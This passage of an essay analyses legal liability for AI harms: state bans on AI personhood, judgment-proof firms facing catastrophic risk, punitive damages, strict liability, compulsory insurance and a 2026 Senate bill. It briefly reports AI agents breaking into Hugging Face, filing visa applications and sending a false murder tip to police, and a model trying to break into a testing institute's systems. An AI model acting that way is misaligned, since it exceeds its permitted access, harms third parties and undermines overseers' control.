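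Some sponsors have religious reasons, but many also worry about liability. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and its sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator proposed a bill that September to prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

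These laws change little for now, since no AI system had legal personhood. They mainly stop judges from recognizing it later. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a study of the bills, objects that a ban does not make companies more accountable, because courts can already hold them responsible. That is a fair description of present law, but a ban does block the empty-fund defense that Chesterman fears. It also denies personhood to any robot that might one day merit it, and none of the laws has an expiry date. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law on separation-of-powers grounds, and the case was pending in June 2026.

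The bans may also leave a loophole. The commentators in AI Frontiers note that the four laws do not address whether an AI can run a company, which is already a legal person. If so, someone injured by the company could sue it in the ordinary way, but might recover only what its owners had left in it.

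## Liability for a global catastrophe

In their 2015 column, White and Baum described a harm that falls between a single crash and a global catastrophe: one fault that strikes every self-driving car at once. Suppose a manufacturer sends a faulty update to a million cars, one car in a hundred crashes, and the average crash does $3 million of harm. The total is:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × $3,000,000 = $30 billion

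A court might find these cases easier to decide than an isolated crash, because 10,000 similar crashes on one morning would be strong evidence of a defect. Collecting damages would be harder, because a manufacturer that could pay for 10,000 crashes spread over twenty years might go bankrupt if they all happened on the same day.

Software agents could fail together in the same way. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three providers of underlying models, so a defect in one model could cause losses at many businesses at once.

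The column also observed that people neglect rare disasters until one occurs. Insurers have done so more than once. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the COVID-19 lockdowns surprised them and caused ruinous losses. But insurers took the Y2K computer bug seriously before anything went wrong, because disaster stories about it were everywhere in the 1990s. AI may be closer to Y2K. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had privately begun to plan for a catastrophic incident, though the plans concerned the political and public backlash rather than prevention.

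### Why the threat of damages weakens

A successful lawsuit needs a claimant, a working court and a defendant who can pay, and human extinction would leave none of these. A lesser catastrophe might leave the courts working but the defendant insolvent. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios where compensation would not be feasible.

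Liability could still be useful if the prospect of paying made firms more careful beforehand. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is:

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is at most:

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

That is 1/200 of the expected harm. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages a court would order, so liability only partly deters it.

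Suppose the firm could halve the risk by spending $100 million. This would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $25 million in expected damages, so the firm would not spend the money if damages were its only concern.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* cites a general version of this argument by the economist Steven Shavell. A firm has assets *y* and could cause a larger harm *h*. If it spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p(x)*. The firm chooses *x* to minimize *x + p(x)y*, so it stops spending where *–p′(x)y = 1*, when another dollar of care saves it only a dollar in expected damages. Society would want it to continue until *–p′(x)h = 1*, when another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm. With the figures above, the firm stops when another dollar would still prevent $200 of expected harm.

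The real payment could be lower than $50 million, since other creditors may take a share of a bankrupt firm's assets and a government may rescue a firm it considers too important to fail. But firms have reasons besides damages to take care. Their managers would face the catastrophe too, and Trout notes that a firm that wants to survive takes more care as its risk of insolvency rises. Trout also thinks that overconfident founders and a race for market share lead AI developers to take less care.

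According to Trout, studies of environmental damage strongly support the judgment-proof effect. Which AI firms it affects depends on the size of the harm. Using figures from 2025, Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb a $20 billion liability, that startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and that OpenAI's survival would depend on its investors. AI companies have grown since then, but a $10 trillion liability would have bankrupted any of them, since even the first four had stock market values only in the low trillions.

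### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil proposes to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a smaller, related accident injured someone and a court could still compensate them, the developer would also owe punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

In the example, the firm has to expect to pay about $10 billion in all, so the award must be larger if the small accident is less likely. If the small accident has a 1-in-5 chance of happening, the award must be:

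$10 billion ÷ 0.2 = $50 billion

That is everything the firm has. If the chance is 1 in 50, the award must be $500 billion, ten times what the firm could pay. The scheme would still do some good, because the firm would face a 1-in-50 chance of losing all $50 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. This is a tenth of the target but 20 times the $50 million it would otherwise expect to pay. The scheme works fully only if warning accidents are much more common than the catastrophe.

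Weil's proposal would also require a change in the law, because American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that requirement. The size of the awards is another obstacle. If the small accident did $100 million of harm, a $50 billion award would be 500 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would be constitutional. Weil would divert part of the money into an AI safety fund, which would at least avoid giving one injured person a fortune. Weil would also have legislators announce the rule before the first case, since a developer can't respond to a penalty it doesn't expect.

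The proposal works only if the precautions that best prevent the small accident also reduce the large risk. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) discusses a 2026 breach in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The data reportedly taken were fairly harmless, mainly answers to a test of hacking ability. A stronger agent with the same fault might do far more damage, so this looks like the kind of accident that should bring a large award. If the best way to prevent a repeat were to make agents respect limits in general, the award would also reduce the larger danger. But OpenAI might find it cheaper to block its agents from a list of well-known websites.

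Critics worry that firms would choose the second kind of fix and suppress only the small accidents. The catastrophe would then be as likely as before, with fewer warnings. Weil accepts this problem and would make the award depend heavily on how closely the small harm and the large risk respond to the same precautions. A court would need expert evidence on that and an estimate of the chance of something that has never happened. If it settled on 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the $50 billion award would shrink to $5 billion.

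Very large awards would also give firms a reason not to look for accidents. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, according to Porcaro. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's agents tried to fill in US visa applications and sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and that the authorities heard about it only months later. Anthropic itself seems to have found out late, while searching old logs. The White House responded by ordering the leading AI companies to immediately disclose any such incidents they knew of. Weil's scheme would probably have to require companies to search for incidents as well as disclose them.

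### The strict liability debate of 2026

Weil also considers having courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, which would make it subject to strict liability. This idea gained support in 2026. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would be fair because it would shift the risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues.

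Strict liability would change little for the largest harms. Suppose the victims of the $10 trillion catastrophe had a 1-in-4 chance of proving negligence. The firm's expected payment would be $12.5 million, and strict liability would raise it to $50 million, which is still 200 times too low. It would have more effect in smaller accidents, where the firm can pay. It would also help Weil's scheme, because more of those accidents would lead to successful claims.

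Kahn lists three downsides of strict liability: it might not work, it could limit open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

A developer that publishes an open-source model can't monitor or recall the copies, and may earn nothing from them. Strict liability for everything strangers did with the model would give the developer a strong reason not to publish it. A developer with few assets might publish anyway because it would have little to lose, so the rule would have the most effect on the developers best able to pay.

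The third downside is that liability could concentrate more of the economy in a few AI companies. If a developer were liable for whatever a bank did with its model, it might prefer to offer the banking service itself and keep both the control and the profit, though this could also make the service safer.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends a narrower version, with strict liability for only some AI harms and possibly lighter rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars. The criminal liability in Hawley and Murphy's bill could also help, because the threat of prison can deter managers even if their firm could not pay the damages it owed. However, criminal liability too requires courts that still function.

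### Compulsory insurance

Insurance replaces a rare loss with regular premiums. If the insurer charges careful firms less, they benefit from being careful now, even if the accident never happens. A judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure against debts it would never pay, so the law would have to require insurance.

Insurers can't offer enough cover to fix the problem in the example. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and that the capital behind all US property and casualty insurance is about $1.1 trillion. A $20 billion policy would have an expected payout of $20 million for the catastrophe, so a premium based on this risk would be far smaller than the $10 billion of expected harm. Trout therefore doesn't expect insurers to do much about the biggest developers being judgment-proof.

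Trout's case for compulsory insurance depends more on what insurers do besides paying claims. They can inspect a firm, refuse to cover it until it improves, and fund safety research that no single firm would pay for. The best precedent is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on the results. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the paper.

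A badly designed insurance requirement could achieve almost nothing. Trout expects that if lawmakers made many AI businesses carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would buy their policies from insurers they owned. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, from a financially strong insurer they do not own.

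Insurers would probably refuse to sell much more than $500 million of such cover. Trout therefore suggests that the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. A mutual could draw on the developers' engineers, and its members would have a financial interest in each other's safety. If the developers didn't form one, the government could force insurers to share the risk.

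Insurers might also have an interest in keeping standards low. In a negligence case, courts often judge a firm by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could reduce its payouts by making sure every firm met a modest standard, without paying for research that might raise that standard. Trout thinks strict liability would largely remove this incentive, because the insurer would have to pay for the harm however well the firms compared with each other. So strict liability may be more useful with insurance than alone.

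Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, since insurers have struggled to tell safe firms from risky ones in cybersecurity. Trout concedes the difficulty but replies that an insurer can require particular safeguards without knowing the exact risk. The insurer can also charge more for larger operations, which would discourage firms from expanding too fast even if it did not make them more careful.

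No private insurer can cover extinction. The hope is that precautions against insurable disasters would also make extinction less likely. Weil's punitive damages depend on a similar condition. For risks between insurable disasters and extinction, Trout and colleagues suggest government backing and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. They warn that a disaster causing $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover, as they did for terrorism after 2001.

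Trout also mentions a scheme in which the government would charge developers a premium for risks that nobody can insure. In the example, the premium would be $10 billion, the full expected harm. It would amount to a tax on dangerous activity, and no victim would have to sue. The government would still have to estimate the risk, and a firm worth $50 billion might stop the activity rather than pay.

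### Rules that apply before the harm

A regulator could order the firm to take the $100 million precaution. The order would be just as binding on a firm with few assets, provided the regulator could enforce it by closing the firm. Rules like this, which apply before any harm occurs, include licensing, testing and bans.

Kovač similarly argues that the debate over how to control the hazards of AI comes down to finding efficient safety regulation, because the people and companies responsible for an AI system may be judgment-proof.

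Shavell, whose work Kovač draws on, compared liability with regulation on four points. Liability has the advantage when firms understand their risks better than a regulator does, and it is usually cheaper to run because courts act only after an accident. Regulation has the advantage when firms can't pay for the harm they cause or might never be sued. A global catastrophe meets both conditions for regulation. But the difference in knowledge still favors liability, because nearly all the expertise on advanced AI is inside the industry, as Trout observes. A regulator that depended on the developers for information could order the wrong precautions.

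In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would combine a duty of care with rules that apply before harm occurs. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", and that the government might gain the power to block the release of certain models. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps.

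Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the bill would cover only the most advanced models and that a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block one. The negotiators, Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, which would address part of the knowledge problem.

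The draft's later progress is unclear. On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill the following week. That bill may be this draft, but the negotiators had published no text by 14 September. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee unveiled her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October.

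If courts enforced the duty of care only after a catastrophe, a claim under it would have the same weakness as any other claim against a judgment-proof firm, which could not pay the damages. The commerce secretary's power to demand proof would make the duty useful earlier. The power to block a model's release would be stronger still, but it may come too late for some dangers, because a model could do serious damage during testing. Porcaro cites a case in which a model tried to break into the systems of the UK's AI Security Institute while the institute was testing it.

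The draft would also override state AI laws. Most American tort law is state law, so if the final clause is broad, it might remove some people's claims for ordinary injuries in exchange for protection against a catastrophe. A narrow clause would leave those claims alone.
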